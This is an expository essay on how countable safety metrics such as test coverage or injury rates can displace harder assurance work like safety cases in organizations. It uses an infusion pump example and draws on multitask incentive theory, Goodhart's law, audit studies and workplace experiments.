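# Why countable safety metrics displace harder forms of assurance in organizations

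## Metrics, safety arguments and what it means for one to displace the other

Organizations that build hazardous things, such as drug pumps, aircraft or AI models, have to persuade other people that those things are safe enough to use. They can offer a number or an argument. At a company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate, one team might report 95% test coverage, meaning that its automated tests run 95% of the pump's code. Another team might have to argue that a rare failure, a battery dying while the patient walks down the corridor, cannot kill anyone. A director who has never seen the code can compare 95% with last quarter's 91%. Checking the battery argument takes an engineer who knows the pump, and that engineer may still have doubts afterwards.

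If the company's board, customers and regulator all ask for the coverage figure and hardly anyone asks about the battery, the battery team may find it harder to get staff, time or attention. Economists, health researchers and accident investigators have all looked for effects of this kind under different names, so the terms need defining first.

A countable metric is a safety number that an outsider can read and compare without expert knowledge of the system. Examples include test coverage, injury rates and scores on a standard test. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why such numbers are easy to use outside the setting that produced them. Nguyen gives every student essay a page of comments and a letter grade. The comments draw on months of shared conversation, so a stranger can do little with them. The grade leaves out that context, but the deans and employers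 who receive it can average it with other grades.

Whether a result is countable in this sense depends on who can read it, not on whether the work was quantitative. An engineer's estimate that a valve will fail once in ten million hours is not countable, because an outsider who does not know the assumptions behind it cannot judge it.

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that, in principle, engineers would have to consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong in it. Because their time is finite, they can offer credible reasons and evidence but never a guarantee. Much assurance relies on checklists. The guidelines for airliner software, known as DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs but do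 not explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. This approach has a strong record. According to Rushby, no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software as of 2015, although some had come from faulty requirements. He has doubts about using it for new kinds of system, for which past experience is a weaker guide.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It supplies the reasoning that a checklist leaves out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one application in one operating environment. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They stress that writing the document is the smaller part of the work. Aircraft are safe to fly because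 engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument.

### A safety case in miniature

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that pump makers submit a safety case. It divides a case into claims about the system, evidence for them, and arguments linking the two. Evidence can be test data, but also analysis, established facts or expert opinion. Arguments can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative.

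Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare the arrangement to a trial. A jury that hears only a prosecutor's argument, with no fingerprints or witnesses, will have reasonable doubts. A jury that receives a box of fingerprints with no explanation will not know what they have to do with the defendant. Their worked example is the pump's battery. A patient who walks to the bathroom takes the pump along on battery power, and if the battery runs out the pump stops and the patient gets too little of the drug. Cut down to its core, with illustrative evidence added for the second sub-claim, the case looks like this:

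| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump's design adequately controls the danger of a flat battery |
| Sub-claim A | An alarm starts at least 10 and at most 15 minutes before the battery runs out |
| Evidence for A | Timed tests, plus an analysis of the algorithm that estimates remaining battery life |
| Sub-claim B | Ten minutes is long enough for a caregiver to reach the pump and plug it in |
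| Evidence for B | Timings of how fast staff respond on the kind of ward where the hospital will use the pump |
| Doubt | Old batteries lose power faster, so tests on new ones may overstate the warning time |

This doubt could defeat the whole case. If the company tested only fresh batteries, a worn one might leave the nurse four minutes, and evidence that ten minutes is enough would be irrelevant. To remove the doubt, the company would need to test a mixture of new and well-used batteries under different electrical loads. A full case would also have to show that somebody will hear the alarm over the other machines in the room, and that it won't sound so early that staff learn to ignore it.

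Evidence for sub-claim A is easy to count. The company can report that the alarm started on time in 200 out of 200 tests, a result anyone can understand. But Weinstock and Goodenough warn that a team that only shows it has met its requirement can lose sight of the danger the requirement is meant to address. The 200 tests don't show whether ten minutes is the right figure for a busy ward at night. Sub-claim B covers that question, and answering it requires observing how nurses work.

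Metrics can support a safety case rather than displace it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists test coverage results among the ordinary evidence in a traditional engineering safety case, along with design verification and formal proofs. Problems can begin when people circulate a metric without the argument that gave it meaning.

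### Three complaints about metrics

People who distrust a metric may mean different things. One is that the metric is invalid, meaning it doesn't track what it stands for. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's use of conviction rates to judge how well countries were fighting sex trafficking. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict and would look worse.

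A second complaint is gaming: people raise the number without improving the thing. New York published death rates for surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the adjusted rates fell. Some researchers suspected that hospitals had merely started to record more risk factors, as Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, report. More recorded risk factors make the same patients look sicker on paper and the same results look better. (Honest improvements in record-keeping would do this too, which is one reason gaming is hard to prove.)

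Displacement occurs when the weight people place on a metric reduces the effort, money or influence given to safety work that is hard to measure. Some writers call it crowding out. The definition includes influence because a safety team can keep its whole budget and still lose its say over whether a product ships. Proposed mechanisms include the multitask problem and surrogation. The multitask problem is the distortion that arises when an employer can measure and reward only some of a person's duties. Surrogation occurs when people treat a measure as if it were the goal, even when no reward depends on it.

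Goddard and colleagues call the neglect of whatever a scheme leaves unmeasured "tunnel vision", and they cite a 1993 study of British maternity services by their co-author Smith. The measure was the perinatal mortality rate, which counts deaths around the time of birth. Although this is an important measure, Smith found that managers concentrated on it at the expense of other aspects of performance and gave long-term outcomes less attention than before. There was also some suggestion that the metric's definition influenced how doctors reported the timing of deaths, so it may have been gamed.

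Practitioners draw these distinctions too. In focus groups run by Lester, Hannon and Campbell (2011, *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators*), British family doctors raised gaming, misinterpretation and tunnel vision as separate side effects of quality indicators. Focus groups can show that doctors recognise a problem, but not how large it is.

Distinguishing these complaints matters because they call for different remedies. A better-designed measure fixes invalidity, and checks on the data discourage gaming, but neither gets the neglected work done. Both could make the neglect worse, since managers have good reason to give more weight to a number they have learned to trust.

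The complaints often apply to the same metric. For years the website Charity Navigator ranked charities largely by how little they spent on overhead. Nguyen describes how handing out water purifiers improved a charity's ranking, while hiring a specialist in waterborne bacteria lowered it. The overhead ratio was a poor guide to good work, and it also gave charities a reason to do without the specialist. The ratio alone cannot show whether any charity did so.

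### What it takes to show displacement

To show that a metric has displaced harder forms of assurance, we need evidence that the metric gained influence over decisions, that the harder work shrank or failed to grow, and that other factors, such as cost, haste or competition, do not explain the change.

A metric's weight is the consequences attached to it, and it grows when somebody publishes the metric, ties pay or a licence to it, or starts opening meetings with it. A metric that nobody acts on is unlikely to displace anything, and Goddard and colleagues note that without suitable incentives organizations may largely ignore performance data.

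It is more difficult to find out whether the harder work shrank, because by definition nobody has a good measure of it. Researchers have to rely on budgets, headcount, hours, testimony, or records of whether a safety objection ever changed a decision. They can't use the metric itself. In 1995 the British government declared its Patient's Charter a success because waiting times, the Charter's own main measure, had improved. Goddard and colleagues call such exercises tautological, since they don't assess the care that the Charter left out. Counting safety cases would be no better, because a company can go on producing the document after the thinking has stopped, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". The words "fail to grow" cover cases where the work falls behind without a budget cut, as when a product becomes twice as dangerous but the team that studies its dangers stays the same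 size.

Adjusted death rates after surgery fell in New York after the state began to publish them, but they fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which published nothing, so publication may not explain the fall. The same caution applies to claims that a metric caused harm. If a safety team loses a third of its people in the year a new dashboard arrives, the cause may be the dashboard, poor sales, or management's alarm at a rival's launch date. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, but comparison with a similar organization that never adopted the dashboard would help considerably.

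### The case for metrics

Britain provided such a comparison when Wales gained its own government in 1999, and the results favour metrics. Wales stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools in 2001, while England continued. *A natural experiment in school accountability*, by Burgess, Wilson and Worth, compared the two countries before and after the change and found that Welsh schools became markedly less effective relative to English ones. *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, by Bevan and Wilson at the University of Bristol, put the average loss at almost two GCSE grades per student per year (GCSEs are exams taken at about 16). Schools in the top quarter showed no effect, and the poorest schools fell behind the most. Gaming by English schools did not account for the gap.

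England introduced public star ratings for hospitals in 2000 and Wales did not. English waiting times then fell relative to Welsh ones. Bevan and Wilson attribute the improvement to reputation, because managers did not want to be named at the bottom of a list. They also report that English hospitals concentrated on the very long waits that threatened their targets, to the detriment of patients who had waited much less. Both studies judged performance by outcomes that the public rankings emphasised, so the warning about circular evaluation partly applies to them. Still, exam grades and waiting times matter to pupils and patients, and the Welsh policy of trusting professionals did worse on both.

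Measurement can also reveal poor judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts with formal or statistical rules in predicting human health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and their advantage held regardless of the experts' experience. Experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. How far this applies to safety engineering is uncertain. Researchers can score a prediction about a patient once the outcome is known, but a failure that may happen once in the life of a fleet provides almost no outcomes to score predictions against. The same lack of outcomes means that engineers who argue that the failure cannot happen have had little feedback on their judgement.

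Arguments are easier to slant in one's own favour than a fixed, public test, because whoever writes a safety case chooses which dangers to list and how to describe them. Rushby regards confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as a central problem in judging such cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who must write a safety case start from the position that the model is safe, and that their company, which very likely would not stop if the case failed, will press them to make it look good. He would rather have companies publish the strongest evidence on both sides. He also gives the counterargument that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that dropping the demand for a safety case tells them they can go ahead without a good reason to think it safe.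 Feakins and colleagues reply from an engineering perspective that a properly made case gathers evidence of risk throughout development, so the fault Greenblatt describes lies in cases written at the end.

Although Nguyen has doubts about data, he calls the demand for it a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and concedes that trusting local experts can let corruption in. So some displacement may be an improvement. Moving the budget for the pump company's battery argument to better tests is money well spent if the argument was a formality, but a serious loss if the engineers writing it were about to discover that no nurse on the night shift could reach the pump in ten minutes. The coverage figure can't distinguish these cases, because it would be 95% in both.

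## Theories of displacement: incentives, trust in numbers and auditing

Economists explain displacement by what a person gains from each extra hour of work. Holmström and Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where they asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer can measure at least part of their work well.

In earlier models, a job was a single task, and the best policy was to pay for results. The only reason to limit bonuses was that results depend partly on things the employee can't control, and a cautious person wants extra pay for taking that risk. With a perfect measure of the work, an employer could avoid this problem and pay the full value of every unit.

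Jobs usually involve several tasks. Holmström and Milgrom's main example is teaching, and their model covers a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how the tasks affect each other.

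### The multitask model, step by step

An engineer at the infusion pump company puts part of their effort, a, into automated tests, which raise the coverage figure, and the rest, b, into the argument about the flat battery. The company pays a salary plus a bonus of s for each unit of a. It pays nothing extra for b because it has no measure of b.

Suppose the engineer's private cost of working is

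C = ½a² + ½b² + g·a·b − 6(a + b)

The squared terms mean that each further unit of a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term means that the engineer likes the work, at least at first, and would do some of both tasks for the salary alone. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point. Displacement depends on this assumption, because a bonus can only displace work that somebody would otherwise have done.

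Each unit of testing makes the next unit of battery work harder by an amount g. When g is positive, the tasks compete, as they do for anyone with a limited number of productive hours in the day. When g is negative, each task makes the other easier.

The engineer chooses a and b to make the bonus minus the private cost, s·a − C, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task brings no further gain, so both derivatives are zero:

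a + g·b = 6 + s

b + g·a = 6

The second equation is the same as b = 6 − g·a. The bonus does not appear in it, so the bonus can affect the battery work only by changing the amount of testing. Solving the pair gives

a = 6/(1 + g) + s/(1 − g²)

b = 6/(1 + g) − g·s/(1 − g²)

for any g between −1 and 1, as long as b stays above zero. The table adds the limiting case g = 1, in which the engineer cares only about total effort.

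| g | How the tasks are related | (a, b) with no bonus | (a, b) with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 6 in total, in any mix | (9, 0) |
| 0.5 | They compete | (4, 4) | (8, 2) |
| 0 | Unrelated | (6, 6) | (9, 6) |
| −0.5 | Each makes the other easier | (12, 12) | (16, 14) |

With g = 0.5, the bonus doubles the testing and halves the battery work. Total effort rises from 8 to 10, so a manager would see the engineer working harder. Raising the bonus to 6 stops the battery work altogether. With g = −0.5, the original bonus increases both kinds of work. This could happen if writing tests taught the engineer how the battery software behaves, which would make the battery argument quicker to write. So a metric displaces harder work when the tasks compete for effort, and promotes it when they complement each other.

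The sign of g depends on whether doing one task makes the other easier for the person who does both. A sound battery argument might also make the test results far more useful to the company, but Holmström and Milgrom find that such a link in the value of the output does not have a similar effect on the best bonus.

Displacement isn't always a loss to the company. If the metric is perfect, the bonus that creates the most value for company and engineer together is

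s = (value of a unit of a) − g × (value of a unit of b)

If g is 0.5 and each kind of work is worth 3 per unit, the best bonus is 1.5. It moves the engineer from 4 units of each to 6 units of tests and 3 of battery work, and the company is right to accept the loss of battery work. If battery work is worth 6 per unit and tests are still worth 3, the best bonus is zero. A bonus of 3 would leave the total value of the work at 36, and the company would have to compensate the engineer for the extra effort. If battery work is worth 8, the best policy is to fine the engineer for writing tests.

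An imperfect metric adds the lottery problem, so the right-hand side must be divided by 1 + rσ²(1 − g²), where r is the engineer's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the metric. Noise therefore reduces the bonus, but the best bonus may be zero even when the metric is perfectly accurate, a result that one-task models never gave.

In Holmström and Milgrom's sharpest example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, advice or attention to detail. They assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. On a fixed fee, the builder works until the work stops being pleasant and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. The best contract has no bonus for punctuality, because even a tiny one would lead the builder to focus entirely on the deadline and make the job worthless. Holmström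 and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality, often do.

### The model's remedies

The direct remedy is to measure the neglected task and pay for it. If the pump company could pay 3 per unit for both tasks, with g = 0.5, the engineer would supply 6 units of each. Displacement matters most where the neglected task can't be measured and paid for, and the model's remedies for those cases are indirect.

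The company can weaken the bonus on the task it can measure. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture in economics, explains that the employee then gives up less by spending an hour on the other task. A weaker bonus for tests therefore acts like a subsidy for battery work, but it also reduces effort on tests.

The company can also give the two jobs to different engineers. An engineer who only writes tests would supply 9 units at a bonus of 3, and a colleague who only works on the battery would supply 6 whatever bonus the tester receives. The company pays two salaries, but it no longer has to choose between rewarding tests and protecting the argument. Holmström and Milgrom prove a more general result for two identical workers and many small tasks. The employer should give all the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and all the hard-to-measure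 ones to the other, with weak bonuses and a lighter load. No task should be shared, because both workers would need a bonus for it and both would bear its risk.

They concede that this oversimplifies real jobs, because employers can't always separate tasks. For example, writing pump software quickly and writing it carefully are parts of the same task, and a second person can't add the care afterwards.

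The remaining remedy is to control what else the employee may do. A weaker bonus makes other activities more tempting, so an employer that can't reward the main task well should restrict them. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission can run personal errands during working hours while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage may not make private phone calls. Holmström likewise defends bureaucratic rules as a substitute for bonuses that would do damage. A rule against pulling engineers off hazard analysis to help with a product launch would work this way.

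The evidence Holmström and Milgrom cite is about selling. Electronics firms tended to use salaried sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and independent agents on commission elsewhere. Burger chains took at most 10% of a franchisee's sales as royalties, which gave the franchisee a strong reason to sell more, but they typically paid no bonus to the managers of the nearly identical restaurants they owned themselves. These patterns fit the model but are not direct evidence about safety.

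Holmström's lecture includes a safety case, the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP pressed its exploration arm to explore more aggressively. Finding oil is easy to see, while a slightly late repair to a backup system is harder to see and appears to carry very little risk at the time. Holmström describes this pressure as one likely cause among many. The lecture's other scandals are mostly examples of gaming. Wells Fargo branches opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 Atlanta schools.

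### Hiring people who care about the unmeasured part

All these remedies take the employee's preferences as given. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, ask whom a company should hire when one manager must divide money or time between two goals and the company measures one of them much better than the other. The company can't split this decision into two jobs. The manager knows things the board doesn't, including which spending would improve the numbers without improving the results.

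Their answer is to appoint someone who cares more than the board does about the badly measured goal. Suppose a board wants to divide resources evenly between profit and safety. Its measure of profit has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, and its measure of safety has one of 0.3. With simple values for the model's other quantities, their formulas give the following:

| Manager | Share for safety if left alone | Bonus rate on profit | Bonus rate on safety | Average share safety gets |
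|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the board's preferences | 50% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Cares more about safety | 65% | 0.375 | 0.225 | 50% |

A manager who agrees with the board gives safety too small a share because the profit bonus is stronger. A safety-minded manager starts by giving it a larger share, and the bonuses reduce that share to what the board wants. The best contract for the safety-minded manager has an even weaker incentive on the badly measured goal, and a stronger one on the well-measured goal, than the contract for a like-minded manager. Holmström and Milgrom would instead have weakened both incentives.

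If this is right, outsiders can't infer from a pay contract that a company neglects safety. A company might pay its chief executive entirely on profit because it chose someone who would look after safety anyway. A board that wanted only profit would offer much the same contract but hire someone else. Chaigneau and Sahuguet make the same point about firms that advertise environmental and social goals but barely reward them, a practice critics call window dressing. The argument works only if the board cares about the badly measured goal and can tell a committed candidate from one who merely sounds committed in interviews.

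The model also predicts displacement through hiring. As a company's safety metrics improve, it has less need for managers who care strongly about safety, so it appoints fewer of them. If managers' preferences make up a company's culture, better measurement of a goal moves the culture away from that goal. This is efficient in the model because the better metric makes up for managers' weaker concern for safety, but it would be dangerous if the board overestimated the metric's quality.

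### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Many writers would classify all of this under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The law covers several failures, most of which involve no displacement. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, using a goal G that someone cares about and a metric M that they act on instead.

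Regressional Goodhart occurs because the metric equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest score tends to favor lucky errors. If the pump company tests batteries from twenty suppliers, and luck accounts for half of the variation in the scores, a winner that scored ten points above average is probably only about five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats it as the easiest variant to correct for, since a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score.

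How much harm errors in a metric do depends on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is only very weak. When very large errors are common enough relative to variation in the goal, higher scores within the top range go with worse results. A safety score that leaves out a rare disaster could plausibly have errors of this kind.

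Extremal Goodhart occurs when a choice leads outside the range in which the metric worked. Suppose ordinary pumps warn of a flat battery five to fifteen minutes ahead, and those that warn earlier have fewer accidents. A designer who maximizes warning time might build an alarm that starts two hours ahead, and nurses would learn to ignore it. This failure is harder to foresee than noise because there is no sign of it in the data on ordinary pumps.

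Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the number in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Careful teams may have both high test coverage and safe software because carefulness produces both. If a company buys a tool that generates thousands of shallow tests, coverage will rise, but the team will be no more careful than before.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The safety equivalent is a site manager with a bonus for low injury rates who persuades a worker with a broken finger not to report the injury.

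Regressional and extremal failures don't imply displacement. They can occur when someone chooses among finished options, even if nobody has done less work on safety. A causal failure involves displacement if the money for the test generator came out of the budget for hazard analysis, but not otherwise. Displacement by incentives belongs with the adversarial variant. When a regulator offers an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric. The pump engineer's problem has the same structure: enjoyment of the work, minus the effort, plus a bonus for tests. But an adversarial failure can also consist purely of gaming the metric. The manager who hides a broken finger may spend as many hours on hazards as before, so the failure of a metric is not in itself evidence of displacement.

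### Pressure without a bonus

Holmström argues that people work for promotion and the good opinion of their superiors as well as for bonuses, and that these motives cause much the same distortions. The multitask model can therefore apply to safety engineers, even though few of them earn a bonus per test. A change in the accounting system can alter behaviour by itself, because employees learn from it what their boss is looking at.

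Holmström saw a version of this as a 23-year-old planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with between twenty and thirty factories. Head office wanted data for a computer model that would guide investment. The factories' staff were suspicious and supplied the data slowly. The figures would affect their budgets, though not their pay, so they wanted to know which numbers would bring their plants the money they needed.

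The incentive model applies to most workplaces if careers and budgets count as incentives, but it doesn't explain why the person at the top chose to look at a number.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. A calculation that follows fixed rules seems to leave no room for favouritism, so it protects officials who lack the standing to be trusted on their word. A central example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 a federal law required the benefits of a flood control project to exceed its costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's projects, and over the following decades it replaced loose estimates with detailed, uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, whose elite training and secure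 position shielded them from such attacks, also made calculations but kept much more freedom to use their own judgement.

In Porter's account, displacement is chiefly a loss of influence. Experts may keep their jobs, but having studied a valley for twenty years, for example, is no longer enough for their judgment to settle a question. Porter's historical evidence shows how particular bodies came to rely on numbers. It can't show that their decisions got worse, and in some cases the outsiders may have been right to distrust the experts.

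### Making work auditable

An outsider who distrusts an organization can demand an inspection as well as a number. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. He traces this growth to political demands for accountability. According to a summary from the London School of Economics, where Power works, governments were moving from running things directly to supervising them through regulators and organizations' own internal controls.

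Auditors rely on records because they can't inspect a surgeon's judgement or an engineer's unease about a battery. Organizations therefore created quantitative measures and documented procedures for auditors to check, and the work changed to fit them. The clearest example is value-for-money auditing of public bodies, whose name implies a check on whether a policy worked. A case study of Power's research, written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that in practice these audits tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. An auditor might count a hospital's hazard reviews and work out what each one cost, without asking whether any of them had changed anything.

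Auditing also changes who has authority. An article in The Independent on the same trend describes a substantial shift in power from people who do things to people who police them, which would count as displacement even if no budget changed.

Critics complained that Power had not explained how these effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers with a 2021 model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what somebody did. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that keeping such a trail also shapes people's habits. Someone who has spent years recording each decision in a form an auditor can follow may come to think of that as part of deciding well. This would help explain why auditing keeps growing despite complaints about it. Power does not regard auditing as inherently harmful and allows that it can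 add value. For example, an engineer who has to write down why ten minutes' warning is enough may notice that nobody has checked whether it is.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019) make a related argument about occupational safety in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and inductions. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely difficult to demonstrate, organizations offer evidence of safety work instead.

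In a 2020 talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Rae says the safety of work depends on the environment, the people nearby, the way workers do the task, and their tools. Safety work can only help by changing one of these, often through a long chain of steps. For example, a written method statement protects a worker if the worker reads it, remembers it and acts differently on site. Provan has come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

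Organizations have reasons to do safety work even when it prevents no injuries. Some of it shows clients and inspectors that the company is taking care. Some lets managers show themselves that they care. For example, a meeting that will trade safety against cost may begin with five minutes in which managers treat safety as the top priority. The rest keeps the management system running. Rae and Provan think a company that stopped doing safety work couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and those outsiders could stop it from operating.

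Inspectors depend on paperwork for practical reasons. Rae describes roadside crews who maintain water systems and move so often that their own company has to phone the supervisor to find them. The crew therefore knows about an inspection before the inspector arrives. An inspector can read a method statement at any time, so regulators end up regulating safety work.

The daily work of safety staff is some evidence for this account. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety and on affirming that the organization valued it. The professionals found it difficult to change the physical conditions of work, and often could not state an objective for their tasks. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The study is descriptive and has no comparison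 group, so it can't show that demands for proof caused this pattern, or that the professionals would otherwise have spent the time on physical hazards.

The paperwork may also do harm if people believe it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" to describe safety activities that give people unjustified confidence. They find examples in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety practice. A manager who has just signed off a hazard review may be less willing to listen to a worried engineer than one who knows that nobody has reviewed the hazards.

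Unlike most critics of metrics, Rae and Provan also question safety arguments, and Rae's examples of safety work include safety cases as well as compiling injury statistics. A safety case written to satisfy a regulator is, like an injury rate, meant for an outside audience, and both take up time that could have been spent on the site. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about "paper safety" concerns the same problem. Replacing a metric with a demand for arguments would not necessarily move effort back to hazards.

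### Where the theories disagree

These accounts are compatible, and everything they describe could occur in a single company. But they predict different results if the company tried to fix the problem.

Suppose the pump company abolishes its bonus for test coverage and tells managers to ignore the figure in promotion decisions. In the multitask model, the engineer goes back from (8, 2) to (4, 4). If Porter is right, the figure will stay important for as long as customers and the regulator distrust the company's engineers, because the company used it to answer that distrust. Power would also expect little change while auditors and inspectors kept asking for records, and so would Rae and Provan. Holmström could reply that outside pressure is an incentive too, since a company that loses its licence can no longer offer bonuses or promotions. That is reasonable, but it means the remedy has to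 come from the people outside the company who ask for the number.

The theories also differ on whether giving safety work to separate staff protects it. The multitask model implies that specialists on fixed salaries, with no production targets, should be free to do work that nobody can measure. Yet the safety professionals Provan and colleagues studied spent their time mainly on administration and demonstration. Career incentives might explain this, since a finished audit is easier to show to a superior than an accident that didn't happen. Either way, moving safety into its own department may not protect it if the department has to prove its worth with documents.

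The theories also differ over which organizations will rely most on numbers. In the multitask model, a well-run company bases its rewards on how good its measures are and how its tasks interact, so it should tie rewards less closely to a measure when other important work competes for the same effort. In Porter's account, the organizations most exposed to distrust rely most on numbers, whether or not the numbers are good. A young company in a distrusted industry would therefore publish more figures than an old one with a secure reputation, even if its product were harder to measure.

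The theories also differ in what displacement looks like from outside, and this difference is the most awkward one for researchers. In the multitask model the harder work shrinks, so a researcher with access to timesheets would see fewer hours on the battery argument. Power, like Rae and Provan, describes work that keeps its name but changes in character. The safety department might double its staff and produce twice as many hazard reviews, all written for an auditor. Budgets and headcounts would then rise in the organizations where displacement had gone furthest. To detect it, someone would have to find out what the reviews changed, such as whether the company redesigned a part, delayed a launch, or sent somebody to the ward at night to time the nurses.

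## Experiments on people who are paid or judged by a measure

Experimenters can measure work that ordinary workplaces don't, either by paying inspectors to check it secretly or by setting a laboratory task and recording every choice. In these experiments, bonuses for output made some workers more careless, left others as careful as before, and in one case coincided with fewer mistakes. The effect seems to depend largely on whether workers think somebody is checking and whether extra effort on one task has to reduce effort on another.

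### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation means treating a measure as the goal itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, trace this to attribute substitution, which is answering an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing. For example, someone trying to judge whether an infusion pump is safer than last year might instead judge whether its test coverage is higher, which takes only a few seconds to check.

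In the multitask model, the engineer knows that the battery argument matters but neglects it because the bonus is for tests. An engineer who surrogates no longer distinguishes the tests from the safety they are meant to measure, and so might keep neglecting the battery argument even if the bonus were removed.

Pay still affects surrogation. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that it was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when pay depended on several. A plausible reason is that people who see measures give different results are more likely to remember that none of them is the goal. The pump company might therefore do better to base pay on both coverage and, say, the number of faults that hospitals report. But both are countable, and a manager who mistakes neither for safety may still have no time for the battery argument.

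*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, tested whether involvement in strategy protects people from surrogation. Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation. The researchers were surprised to find no such benefit from deliberating about the strategy without choosing it, so longer thought about the goal doesn't seem to explain the effect. Commitment may explain it, since people who picked a goal have a reason to care about it apart from the number. If this carries over to safety work, letting engineers decide part of a safety policy would do more good than asking them to comment on it.

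Measures may also be easier to keep in mind than goals. In the brain-imaging experiment *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the substitution account, but a difference in brain activity doesn't show that people will make bad safety decisions.

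### A bonus for speed and a secret inspection

Surrogation experiments study how managers think. To find out whether the work itself suffers, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS accessories at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5% of it. They didn't record who had made the items they checked, so careless workers ran little risk of being caught.

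The researchers hired inspectors to check everything, either out of the workers' sight or after the workers had gone home. The workers didn't know about the inspections or that they were in an experiment. After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus was paid for every unit above a demanding hourly target and came to roughly 40% of base pay. On the day without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

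The bonus raised output by 16% compared with the letter. The defect rate, measured as a share of all the mistakes workers could have made, averaged 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The rise from 1.2% to 1.6% is an increase of a third, but the estimated increase is 72% in a statistical model that compares different hours worked by the same person. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, which makes percentage changes hard to estimate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

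The letter raised output by 9% over the baseline. The model shows no increase in defects, but average defects did rise in the raw data. This is some evidence, though mixed, against the possibility that people who work faster simply make more mistakes, whatever their motive.

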